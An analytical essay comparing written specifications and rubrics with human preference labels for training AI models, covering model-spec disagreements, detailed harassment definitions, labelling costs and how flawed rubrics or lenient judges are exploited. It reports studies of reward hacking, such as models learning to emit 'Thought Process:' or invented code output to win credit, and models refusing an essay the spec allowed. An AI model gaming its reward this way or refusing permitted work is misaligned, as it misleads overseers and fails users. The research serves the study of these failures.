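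The figure doesn't mean that the Model Spec usually fails. The researchers designed every scenario to cause trouble, and even at the highest level of disagreement, at least one model gave an acceptable answer in about 90% of scenarios. Difficult requests may also cause both disagreement and failure even when the text isn't at fault. But the examples include some real contradictions. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid risky content. When a user requests risky information that has a legitimate use in research, a model breaks one of these rules whether it helps or refuses.

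In another scenario, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges passed all five. The document has no rule that separates a useful refusal from a bare one, although a person comparing the two would probably see the difference at once.

The judges often disagreed too. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, and the judges' kappa was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 gave the course a pass because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. Both were applying the same document, and a human reader could defend either verdict.

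The answers give some support to the claim that models fill gaps from habit. The top priority tended to be ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini, and efficiency for the OpenAI models and Grok. Some of these differences may be deliberate, because the companies train for different things. The disagreement among OpenAI's models is stronger evidence, since one published document covers them all, though OpenAI revised it while it was releasing them.

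### A definition of three hundred lines

Supporters can answer that these gaps only mean the text needs more detail. The best case for this is *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, by Berlin and Swanda (2026), two researchers at Cisco. They sort conversations into categories such as harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Companies usually define each category in a sentence or two, but Berlin and Swanda wrote a separate specification for each, and the one for harassment is over 300 lines long.

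The document defines a conversation as harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that threatens someone or targets them persistently or in a coordinated way. The rest of the document contains rulings on borderline cases, worked examples and instructions on how cautious to be. It also separates what the user intends from what the conversation contains. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the assistant refuses, the intent is harassing but the content isn't.

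Six models labelled 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations per category, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full document. The researchers weighted the results to match ordinary traffic, in which harmful conversations are rare. On harassing intent, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph and 0.4 with the document. This is the 57-fold reduction reported in the paper's abstract, and the best of many results. On intent to commit non-violent crime, the same two models' disagreement rate fell from 7.2 to 2.8. The smallest improvement was on hateful content, where the rate between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus fell from 2.5 to 1.7.

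Long definitions helped most where a category was broad. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, labels for hate speech differed by at most 20 per 1,000 whichever definition a model used. For non-violent crime, which ranges from piracy to drug manufacture, they differed by 209 to 587 per 1,000. Long definitions also require a capable model. GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, tended to react to harmful keywords and ignore the exclusions that followed them. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, Nano was the one that flagged the conversation.

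Berlin and Swanda also compared how three human annotators and three models labelled the same 392 HarmBench conversations using the same full documents. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 did not get a unanimous verdict on the user's intent.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

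The researchers think people can't keep hundreds of lines in mind, so they fall back on intuition. Annotators also tended to file a conversation under one category when several applied. But much of the large gap on non-violent crime may come from a single kind of request. Although the document lists piracy as a crime, three out of four annotators didn't flag a question about downloading a copyrighted film for free. The researchers count about 100 similar cases among the 392 conversations. If these account for most of the split verdicts, one reminder to the annotators about piracy might have closed much of the gap.

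The most useful part of the method is the way the documents improve. People and models revise them in a loop:

1. Models from different companies label 200 to 300 conversations with the current document.
2. A model traces each disagreement to the section that failed to settle it.
3. The model drafts a specific edit to that section.
4. A person accepts, changes or rejects the edit.
5. The models label the same conversations again, to confirm that the edit settled the disagreement without causing new ones.

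The models have to come from different companies because models from the same family share biases and may agree on a case that the text leaves open. Edits are narrow. For example, one established that a threat quoted in a report to moderators doesn't count as harassing content. Most suggestions were right, but a minority contradicted earlier rulings, and the reviewer had to spend time correcting or discarding them.

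The loop accepts the sceptics' first premise but still answers part of their argument, because nobody has to state the whole standard in advance. When a reviewer objects to a verdict, for example because the message is only professional criticism, a model turns the objection into a rule. The reviewer's unstated knowledge is added to the document one case at a time. People still judge a model's output, but they make far fewer judgments than they would when labelling, and the document keeps each rule for later cases.

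The loop works particularly well for categories because a company is entitled to decide what counts as harassment on its own service, so its ruling on a borderline case doesn't have to match what people already believed. But a company can't make the tone of an answer to a worried patient comforting by ruling that it is. Berlin and Swanda tested only content moderation, so it remains open whether the loop would work for qualities that depend on the reader's reaction.

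### When consistent labels are wrong

If three nurses each independently misjudge one case in ten, they will be unanimous only 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). Three models that faithfully apply a document with a wrong ruling will all give the same wrong answer every time the ruling comes up. More agreement can therefore go with more error, and a developer needs a separate test to find out whether the agreed answers are right.

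The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures, and labels based on it missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench. Of 26 missed cases, 17 were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians, and all four human annotators had called 23 of the 26 harassment. The loop improved the document. By version 1.5, the labels' F1 score, which is high only when a method finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms, had risen from 0.47 to 0.65. But comparison with people's labels showed that the document's labels still missed 48% of the harassment.

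Berlin and Swanda don't always treat those labels as the truth. They say some annotators were mistaken to flag political criticism of public figures. Criticising a politician is different from inventing a crime for him, but someone has to decide which one a request involves. That decision determines whether a mismatch counts as a fault in the document or a mistake by the annotators.

The models may also agree partly because they flag less. Under the harassment document, models should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, and in some samples as few as 16 conversations qualified. If a document leads models to flag almost nothing, their labels will match almost all the time. The researchers credit the explicit exclusions, which is plausible, but they didn't test the document's components separately. They also withheld the documents because these describe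 harmful behaviour in detail, so outsiders can't check the rulings.

Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges counted this as a violation because, under the Model Spec, models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Many readers will prefer the refusal to the rule. A revision loop that relied only on disagreement between models would have missed this case, because the models all agreed.

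Consistency is still useful, because a reviewer can find consistent errors and trace them to a line in the definition. If labels vary at random, no one can tell whether the definition is any good. Berlin and Swanda have shown that detailed text can make labels much more consistent. Their evidence that it makes labels more correct is weaker, and for harassment the labels missed almost half of the true cases.

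### Who decides the open cases

After all the revisions, the three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on the ChatGPT conversations. The researchers checked a random sample by hand and judged most of these cases truly ambiguous. The models cited different provisions of the document, all of them real. A person could settle such a case only by applying their own view of how suspicious to be of users. The document sets a level of caution, but two models can read "high" differently. When one user asked how people smoke meth, Opus treated it as a request for information and GPT-5.4 treated it as a request for help with a drug crime. Berlin and Swanda list the case as ambiguous.

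Courts have the same difficulty, and Buyl and colleagues draw on the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin to describe it. For Dworkin, a rule either applies or doesn't, while a judge must weigh a principle against other principles. No list of principles removes the need for this judgment. Legal systems control it through precedent, which develops slowly and leaves time for correction. But a model can repeat the same judgment across millions of conversations before anyone has reviewed it.

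Cisco's list of edge cases works somewhat like precedent, since each disagreement the team investigates can become a lasting ruling. But the reviewer who makes the rulings works for the company, and the people whose messages the models sort have no part in it. With a short set of principles, the judge model makes most of these decisions and nobody records them. A longer document lets a person make more of them and keeps a record, which is a strong reason to prefer it even where it isn't more accurate.

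Labels don't remove the question either, since Anthropic largely let the crowdworkers who labelled its helpfulness and harmlessness data follow their own intuitions. Buyl and colleagues estimated how these annotators ranked the 21 principles from how they decided cases where principles conflicted. Reward models trained on the labels could reproduce that ranking closely, but assistants trained with those reward models did not reliably do so. The rankings of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also differed considerably from the annotators'. So human priorities can get lost between the labels and the finished assistant, even when nobody has to put them into words.

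## Whether writing is cheaper than labelling

Writing a 300-line definition, and adding a ruling whenever models disagree, takes far more work than writing 16 short principles. Supporters still expect it to take less work than labelling, because one text can replace thousands of labels. Whether it does depends on how long a single judgment takes and how much of the model's output people still read.

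### Two accounts in hours

Suppose a developer needs n labels and each takes t hours. Labelling then costs:

n × t

A specification takes D hours to draft and goes through k revisions of r hours each. People also judge v of the outputs that a model produces from it, to see whether the text works as intended, and each of these checks takes as long as a label. The specification costs:

D + k × r + v × t

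The two accounts are equal when:

n = (D + k × r) / t + v

A developer who would need more labels than this saves time by writing.

The next table uses invented figures to show how the formula behaves. Drafting takes 500 hours, all the revisions take 400 in total, and people check 2,000 outputs. Judging an answer about one patient's medicines might take ten minutes, while judging a long legal or financial report might take five hours.

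| | Ten minutes a judgment | Five hours a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and revising | 900 hours | 900 hours |
| Checking 2,000 outputs | 333 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Total | 1,233 hours | 10,900 hours |
| Break-even | 7,400 labels | 2,180 labels |

Slow judgments favour writing. The break-even point falls from 7,400 labels when a judgment takes ten minutes to 2,180 when it takes five hours. With ten-minute judgments, people spend most of their hours writing the text. Longer judgments don't add to that writing time, but they do add to checking time, which takes up 10,000 of the 10,900 hours when each judgment takes five hours. However long a judgment takes, the break-even point can't fall below v, the number of outputs people check.

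OpenAI's 2022 comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts. If each prompt needed one label, the invented specification would take 22% of the labelling hours at ten minutes a judgment and 7% at five hours. If people had to check 16,500 outputs instead of 2,000, the five-hour figure would rise to 51%, and even much faster drafting would barely lower it. The hours needed for expert work therefore depend more on how many outputs people must check than on how fast they write.

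The drafting time is the least well supported of the three figures, because developers seldom publish how many hours they spend writing a specification. An error in it would matter mainly when labels are quick to produce. Doubling it would raise the break-even point by 3,000 labels if each judgment takes ten minutes, but by only 100 if each takes five hours.

Reuse helps in the same limited way. A specification, unlike preference labels, can serve several families of models. If one specification served three generations of models, each generation would account for 300 of the 900 writing hours, and the break-even point at ten minutes per label would fall to 3,800 labels per generation. But people would have to check each new model's outputs again, and a new model may well misapply a passage that the old one applied correctly.

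### Rubrics pay off one prompt at a time

Most rubrics cover a single prompt, so their total cost grows with the number of prompts. If a rubric takes c hours to write and a person would otherwise spend t hours judging each answer, then, leaving checks aside, it saves time once the number of answers to that prompt exceeds:

c / t

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* is a favourable case. Canvas Medical makes software that turns recordings of medical appointments into updates to the patient's chart. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for its notes on 823 cases. A clinician first compared three to five notes on a case and picked the best and the worst, then wrote a rubric. The project accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score across three scoring runs was higher than the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed and 1,646 went into use, two for each case.

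At 17.7 minutes for each accepted rubric, the clinicians spent about 900 hours in total, or 33 minutes for each rubric in use. A judge model then applied the rubrics to ten notes per case from each of seven versions of the software, 57,610 notes in all. That works out to just under a minute of clinicians' time per note, and grading an eighth version would have taken no more of their time. The clinicians still had to judge notes before writing each rubric, so they did some labelling as well as the writing.

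These rubrics also became less useful as scores rose. The median score was about 84% for the first four versions and 95% for the last three, when at least a quarter of the scores were perfect. A rubric can't rank notes that all get full marks, and a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from such notes, so somebody would have to write harder criteria.

The gain can be larger when grading is very slow. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper's rubric took several weeks to write with one of that paper's authors, and the rubrics average 416 criteria. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, while a judge model does it for about $66 and agrees with the experts fairly well (F1 score of 0.83). If writing a rubric took 120 hours and grading an attempt by hand took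 20 (both guesses), the time saved would equal the writing time after six attempts. The study included 646 attempts, or about 32 per paper.

Both projects were tests, which have to grade every answer. Training doesn't need a label for every answer, because a reward model trained on a sample of labels can score the rest. For training, a rubric should therefore be compared with the one or two labels a prompt would otherwise get, and handwritten rubrics then look slow. At 17.7 minutes each, rubrics for 33,000 prompts would take about 9,700 hours, whereas labelling each prompt once, at ten minutes per label, would take 5,500.

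The rubrics would still be cheaper if the model learned as much from each one as from two labels. That is plausible, because a rubric contains more information than a label. But Gunjal and colleagues didn't compare physicians' rubrics with labels from physicians who had worked the same number of hours, and that experiment would be better evidence about cost than any of the figures above.

### From minutes to weeks for one rubric

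Chen and colleagues call the cost of expert-written rubrics prohibitive and see it as the reason researchers turned to automatic methods. The best-known collections tend to report the number of contributors, which doesn't show how long anyone worked. HealthBench had 262 physicians. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals to write questions like those their clients bring, each with 10 to 30 criteria. A second expert reviewed and edited every question. Independent experts later assessed whether each criterion was valid and agreed with 93.9% of them.

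*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,800 hours of work for 101 research questions, or about 28 hours per question. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second gave comments until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. They wrote everything without help from a model. The total may also include grading, since nine annotators marked 303 reports by AI systems against the criteria. The writers had a strong background in science or engineering and chose topics they knew, but they were not specialists in each subject.

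Two benchmarks give some idea of how much money and time professional work takes. *LexRubric* (2026) had three legal experts work in turn on the reference answer and criteria for each task, and paid each expert $44.10 to $73.50. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) took about 1,200 hours to produce 120 financial tasks, including the case files and reference answers.

| Collection | Tasks | Criteria | Reported human effort |
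|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | 262 physicians |
| PRBench | 1,100 | 19,356 | 182 professionals |
| LexRubric | about 650 | 12,337 | $132 to $221 per task |
| PaperBench | 20 | 8,316 | several weeks per rubric |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | about 28 hours per task |
| FinEvo-Bench | 120 | 32 in a worked example | about 10 hours per task |

Rubric length explains only part of the spread. The clinical rubrics had a median of five criteria, or about four minutes per criterion, while Sharma and colleagues' total works out to 65 minutes per criterion. Much of the difference probably comes from writing the questions and from the three rounds of work, which a developer in a hurry could cut back. Rubrics for training may also get less review than those for benchmarks, which researchers build to withstand public scrutiny.

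The most promising way to save time is to reuse criteria. *FinProBench* (2026) derives a general rubric for a financial occupation from documents that people in that occupation produced at work. Each new task then inherits 60% to 70% of its criteria from that rubric. *FinProBench* estimates that this cut the work from about four hours per task to about 35 minutes. In *FinEvo-Bench*, six related tasks share one rubric, so 20 rubrics cover all 120 tasks. Sharing a rubric in this way makes it more like a specification, because the hours spent writing it no longer grow with every prompt.

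Rubrics still take a lot of human work when a model writes the first draft. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can edit PowerPoint files, two models drafted the rubrics and six people spent about 150 hours correcting them. They simulated half-finished work to check whether the rubrics gave sensible partial credit. For *Xpertbench* (2026), models drafted criteria from an expert's reference answer. Experts then developed the drafts into final lists, most with 15 to 40 criteria, and at least one other expert reviewed each list.

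Experts can do much of their reviewing on tasks that the final benchmark leaves out. In *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts examined 32,274 criteria for 1,051 candidate tasks and recommended 3,842 changes, about one for every eight criteria. The final benchmark kept 406 of the tasks.

Models can also make well-written human criteria worse. Sharma and colleagues had a model expand experts' criteria with qualifications and examples, and the judge's agreement with people, measured by F1, fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Agreement was slightly higher when the criteria included short examples.

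The cheapest option is to have a model write the rubrics instead of experts. Canvas Medical's model-written rubrics cost about a thousandth as much as those written by clinicians. On later versions of the software, rankings from the model-written rubrics matched a clinician's ranking of the notes about as well as two clinicians' rankings matched each other. But on the first four versions, the clinicians' rankings matched each other better than the rubrics' rankings matched theirs. Part of the later improvement comes from scores bunching near 100%, which makes any ranking less meaningful.

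### What the hours cost

An hour of writing and an hour of labelling may not cost the same. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, $60 to $150 for lawyers and $60 to $180 for finance experts, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Mercor puts the average on its platform at $111 an hour and the average for AI trainers in general at $31. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint found similar rates of up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist and up to $150 for a poet.

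In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job adverts, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ranges from $24 an hour at one company to $300 at another. The rate in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) is well above any of these medians.

The break-even formula can take account of pay. If writers earn w an hour and the people who label and check earn u, the accounts in dollars are equal when:

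n = (w / u) × (D + k × r) / t + v

If the writers earn $111 and everyone else earns $31, the break-even point in the earlier example rises from 7,400 labels to about 21,300 at ten minutes a judgment. At five hours a judgment, experts would probably have to do the labelling and checking too, so w and u would be about equal and the break-even point would stay at 2,180. Counting money instead of hours therefore makes a specification less competitive with cheap labels but leaves its advantage over expert labels about the same.

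Paid hours may also understate the hours people actually work. For *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for those answers. Each task took hours and then went to someone else for review. Almost all the Mercor workers he interviewed said that demands grew while time limits and pay shrank. One man switched off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, and worked unpaid when he ran over the limit.

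A falling price per task can mean lower quality rather than better methods. A retail expert on another project had her time for each task cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Her job was to write requests that a model would fail, and under this pressure she began asking chatbots how to make them harder. Data companies forbid this because their customers are paying for human expertise.

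### Two readings of a growing bill

Dzieza reports that AI developers have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down what counts as good work in their fields. Developers may therefore still need a lot of human work, even if a little writing can replace a lot of labelling. They don't usually break down this spending, so their suppliers' revenue is the best available guide to it.

Mercor's gross revenue reached an annual rate of about $2 billion by June 2026. Four months earlier, the rate was $760 million according to the Turkish news site Bianet, or $1 billion according to Dagens PS, so it at least doubled in that time. Mercor claims to pay out more than $4 million a day. At its average rate of $111 an hour, that would buy about 36,000 hours of work a day, enough to build a dozen collections the size of ResearchRubrics.

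Sceptics can reasonably conclude that switching to written criteria has moved the human effort rather than reduced it. Among the people Dzieza interviewed, some write rubrics, some grade those rubrics, and some write ideal answers. Others use rubrics to judge a chatbot's answers, which is still labelling, but with better instructions. A doctor's time also costs several times as much per hour as an ordinary labeller's.

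Supporters can reply that cheaper supervision has led developers to train models for more kinds of work. When something gets cheaper, buyers sometimes buy so much more of it that their total spending rises. Dzieza describes a similar pattern, in which models improved quickly at programming, where checks are automatic, and developers then paid experts to create tests for other kinds of work. The data companies now advertise for chefs, archivists, private detectives and wildlife conservation scientists. Few of these occupations would have been worth the cost of an old-style labelling campaign.

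This has plenty of room to continue. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 18,797 tasks in 923 occupations and finds that 29 benchmarks cover only 924 of them. Mercor makes money from such gaps, and tasks without a public benchmark may still appear in private training data, so the map is only a rough guide to how much room remains.

Total spending can't be used to choose between the two readings, because it would grow under both. A more useful measure would be whether the human hours needed to bring a model to a given standard in one field are falling. There is little evidence on this, and it is mixed. Sharing criteria reduced the work per task in *FinProBench*, and Bansal and colleagues got a usable training rubric from experts' grades on about 100 search queries. They expect the method to work in law and medicine but have tried it only on rewriting queries for one data set.

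Other evidence suggests that writing useful tasks gets harder as models improve. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that an expert who wrote linguistics tasks for OpenAI used to find three or four a week that the o3 model couldn't do, but only one or two with GPT-5. If his hours stayed the same, each useful task cost about twice as much. Writing may avoid the rising cost of judging long answers, but finding something the model still gets wrong is also becoming more expensive.

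It is also unclear how scarce expert labour is. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, but he has an interest in investors believing this. A communications expert on a similar platform told Bianet that her project tripled its workforce and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. Both accounts could be accurate if developers are short of doctors and have more writers than they need.

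The spending is evidence against the strong claim that a modest amount of writing is enough, at least for professional work where every task has its own rubric. It doesn't show that a model learns less from an hour of writing than from an hour of labelling. It is also weak evidence about principles, because writing a constitution doesn't take thousands of contractors.

Dzieza expects the number of people in data work to keep rising. In a passage quoted by Longreads, he also expects each job to last only until models can imitate it. If he is right, spending on a given field should fall once models have learned it, even as total spending grows. Developers could test this by comparing what they pay for programming data now with what they paid two years ago.

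## Whether small mistakes are multiplied

Writing principles, rubrics or seed examples saves work because a model applies the same text many times, but each use also repeats any mistakes in it. Some mistakes in a rubric therefore do far more damage than a mistake in a label, as sceptics expect, but others do not. The size of a mistake is a poor guide to the harm it does.

### Scattered and systematic error

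Suppose the error in each item of training data has two parts. All the items share b, and the rest varies independently from item to item with a standard deviation of s. Over n items, the average error is about:

b ± s / √n

More data shrinks the random error, s / √n, but doesn't change the bias, b. If nurses independently pick the wrong answer 5% of the time, a majority of three nurses is wrong 0.7% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 0.1% of the time.

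A mistake is amplified when it pushes training in the same direction on many items. A wrong label directly affects one comparison. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in each of five passes through the data, so a wrong criterion for one prompt would distort 80 scores. Each rewriting principle in Constitutional AI guided about 46,000 rewrites. A fault in the judge model can distort any score, and the medical part of Mahmoud's experiment produced about a million scored answers.

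A mistake can affect many scores without spoiling the training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring and explain why training can tolerate random ones. If a judge passes a share p of the bad answers and fails a share q of the good ones, at random, the gap between the average scores of good and bad answers is:

J = 1 − p − q

With p and q both at 10%, the gap J shrinks from 1 to 0.8, and training still favours good answers. At J = 0 the scores carry no information, and below 0 training favours bad answers. In one surveyed study, researchers reversed the scores for 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. The model Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the scores were correct.

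Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant and collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the scores, although J was still 0.4. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. One Qwen model gained 21 points on a mathematics test when trained with purely random rewards, so results from Qwen may make training look more robust to scoring errors than it is.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that follow a pattern. They trained small open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can mark perfectly, and built faults into the marking program. When the program had no faults, accuracy rose to 85.6%.

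| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Slower, usually with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, because the model first learns to avoid the format |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

The two words had such different effects because a model can write "Certainly!" and then do the sum correctly, but to use the word "python", the model wrote a few lines of code and made up the output. Training therefore rewarded it for not doing the sum at all.

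The checker's error rate before training didn't predict how much its mistakes would harm the trained models. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and progress stalled. They then halved the range by accepting errors on one side only. The checker made fewer mistakes before training, but the trained models did worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

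Some systematic errors do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which faulty tests let some wrong computer programs pass. The faults raised the training score by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and wrong passes didn't become more common during training. The surveyed evidence suggests that an error does the most damage when it rewards bad answers that the model can learn to produce.

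### A wrong line and a missing line

A mistake connected with a written input can reach the trained model by four routes:

- A criterion is wrong.
- A criterion is missing.
- The judge model misapplies a sound criterion.
- Developers reuse the model's flawed outputs as data for later training.

The pharmacist's first rubric for the warfarin question required that the answer does not tell the patient the combination is safe. If she leaves out the word "not", the answer that warns about bleeding falls from 8/10 to 5/10, and "Take them with food" rises from 0 to 3/10. The warning still scores higher because the criterion about bleeding risk outweighs the faulty one. If she reversed every criterion, "Take them with food" would get full marks.

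*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) includes an experiment with reversed rubrics. Gupta and Joshi report that the reversed rubrics reduced the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas incomplete rubrics lowered it gradually. They compare the reversed rubrics to a judge with J below 0.

Small mistakes can stay hidden in rules that look reasonable, whereas few people would reverse a whole rubric by accident, and a reviewer can find a wrong criterion by reading it. One surveyed audit found a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A rule that allows a small percentage error could easily have this effect, and its author might never test it on large numbers.

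A missing criterion is harder to spot because there is no text to question. If the pharmacist deletes the line against skipping warfarin from her later rubric, the answer that dangerously suggests skipping it then outscores the safe one, 8/8 to 5/8.

Under GRPO, the training algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt, the deletion completely reverses the training signal. In a group of just these two answers, the full rubric gives the safe answer an advantage of +1 and the dangerous one −1. After the deletion, these values swap. Every remaining line of the rubric is correct and the judge has applied it correctly, but training now makes the dangerous advice more likely.

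### When the judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, and each prompt had its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that developers often choose because it is cheap, in some runs and gpt-oss-120b, a stronger open model from OpenAI, in the others.

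A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They counted one of these marks as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it, and they weighted each criterion using the rubric's weights.

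| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: verdicts that were wrong passes before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Medicine: share of new credit that was wrong | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science: verdicts that were wrong passes before training | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Science: share of new credit that was wrong | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

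A judge that wrongly passed one medical criterion in ten before training was therefore giving most of its new credit by mistake at the end. The share of new credit given by mistake didn't rise under the strong judge, as it should have if the rise under the weak judge came partly from the model having already earned the easy points. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase of about 25 percentage points under the weak judge, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

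The medical model's answers also got worse on HealthBench, an outside benchmark with criteria from physicians. Under the weak judge, its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 while the training score kept rising. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

The researchers sorted more than 53,000 wrong credits by cause. In about a third, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left unsupported. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of what the criterion required. A rubric for the warfarin question might require the answer to name signs of bleeding that call for urgent care, and a lenient judge might accept "get help if you have any bleeding problems",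 which names no signs. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, divided among these causes in nearly the same proportions.

*MetaRubric* (2026) found a similar fault by deleting the part of an answer that had earned a credit. The judge could still award the credit. Removing that credit could move the answer's score from above its group's average to below it, so that GRPO would train the model away from the answer instead of towards it.

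*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains such results with a simple model:

judge's score = true quality + shared bias + random noise

Random errors give the model nothing to learn, but a consistent bias lets it score well without giving better answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when eight biases were planted in judges, training found six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps. In an extreme case from another study, a judge tended to approve answers that began as if they contained reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:".

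Mahmoud's panel is a better reference than the weak judge, but it can still be wrong. On other answers, its unanimous rejections matched the verdicts of medical and science experts fairly well, with F1 scores of about 0.80. However, three models can all make the same mistake. Another surveyed study found that nine leading judge models made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two independent votes. Mahmoud's team also ran each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

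### When the rubric leaves out what can go wrong

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one they had trained on medical prompts under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

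| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, with more claims and more false ones. This matches the balance of the rubrics. In a sample of about 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. The researchers note that listing the facts a good answer needs is far easier than listing all the ways an answer can be bloated, misleading or subtly false. They didn't retrain with better-balanced rubrics, so the link between the rubrics' balance and the model's answers remains a correlation.

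The panel did not have the rubrics, but its instructions listed the five qualities in the table and said to pay special attention to false claims. With this short, general guidance, the panel found a decline that the detailed rubrics had missed. This supports using principles, at least as a check on rubrics.

These rubrics were generated automatically, not written carefully by physicians, so the result is weaker evidence about expert rubrics than it may seem. They came from a collection of about 110,000 described in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Several models wrote criteria for each prompt from a reference answer and general principles about matters such as clarity and scope, and another step merged their criteria. A model then compared two excellent answers and added criteria for whatever made an answer exceptional. That last step may have tilted the rubrics further towards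 extra content, though nobody has tested this.

*RubricHub* reports that training with these rubrics brought a 14-billion-parameter model to 69.3 on HealthBench, slightly above GPT-5's 67.2. HealthBench also rewards completeness, because criteria for including something carry 76.1% of the weight of its physician-written criteria. Physicians evidently also find it easier to list what an answer should include than what it should not, though the difference is smaller than for models. The overall rating of Mahmoud's trained model fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts, compared with 1.02 on prompts like those it was trained on.

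*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal with another model, Qwen3-4B, and rubrics from the same collection. Training raised the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. The score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

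The researchers blame the way the points are added up. If each line is worth a fixed number of points, a model can make up for a serious failure with easy points. Suppose the pharmacist's full rubric also gives 2 points for a reminder to swallow tablets with plenty of water. A dangerous answer that includes the reminder earns 10/14, while the safe answer without it earns 9/14, even though the rubric still has a line against skipping warfarin.

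Tests on the untrained model's answers showed the same incentive. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

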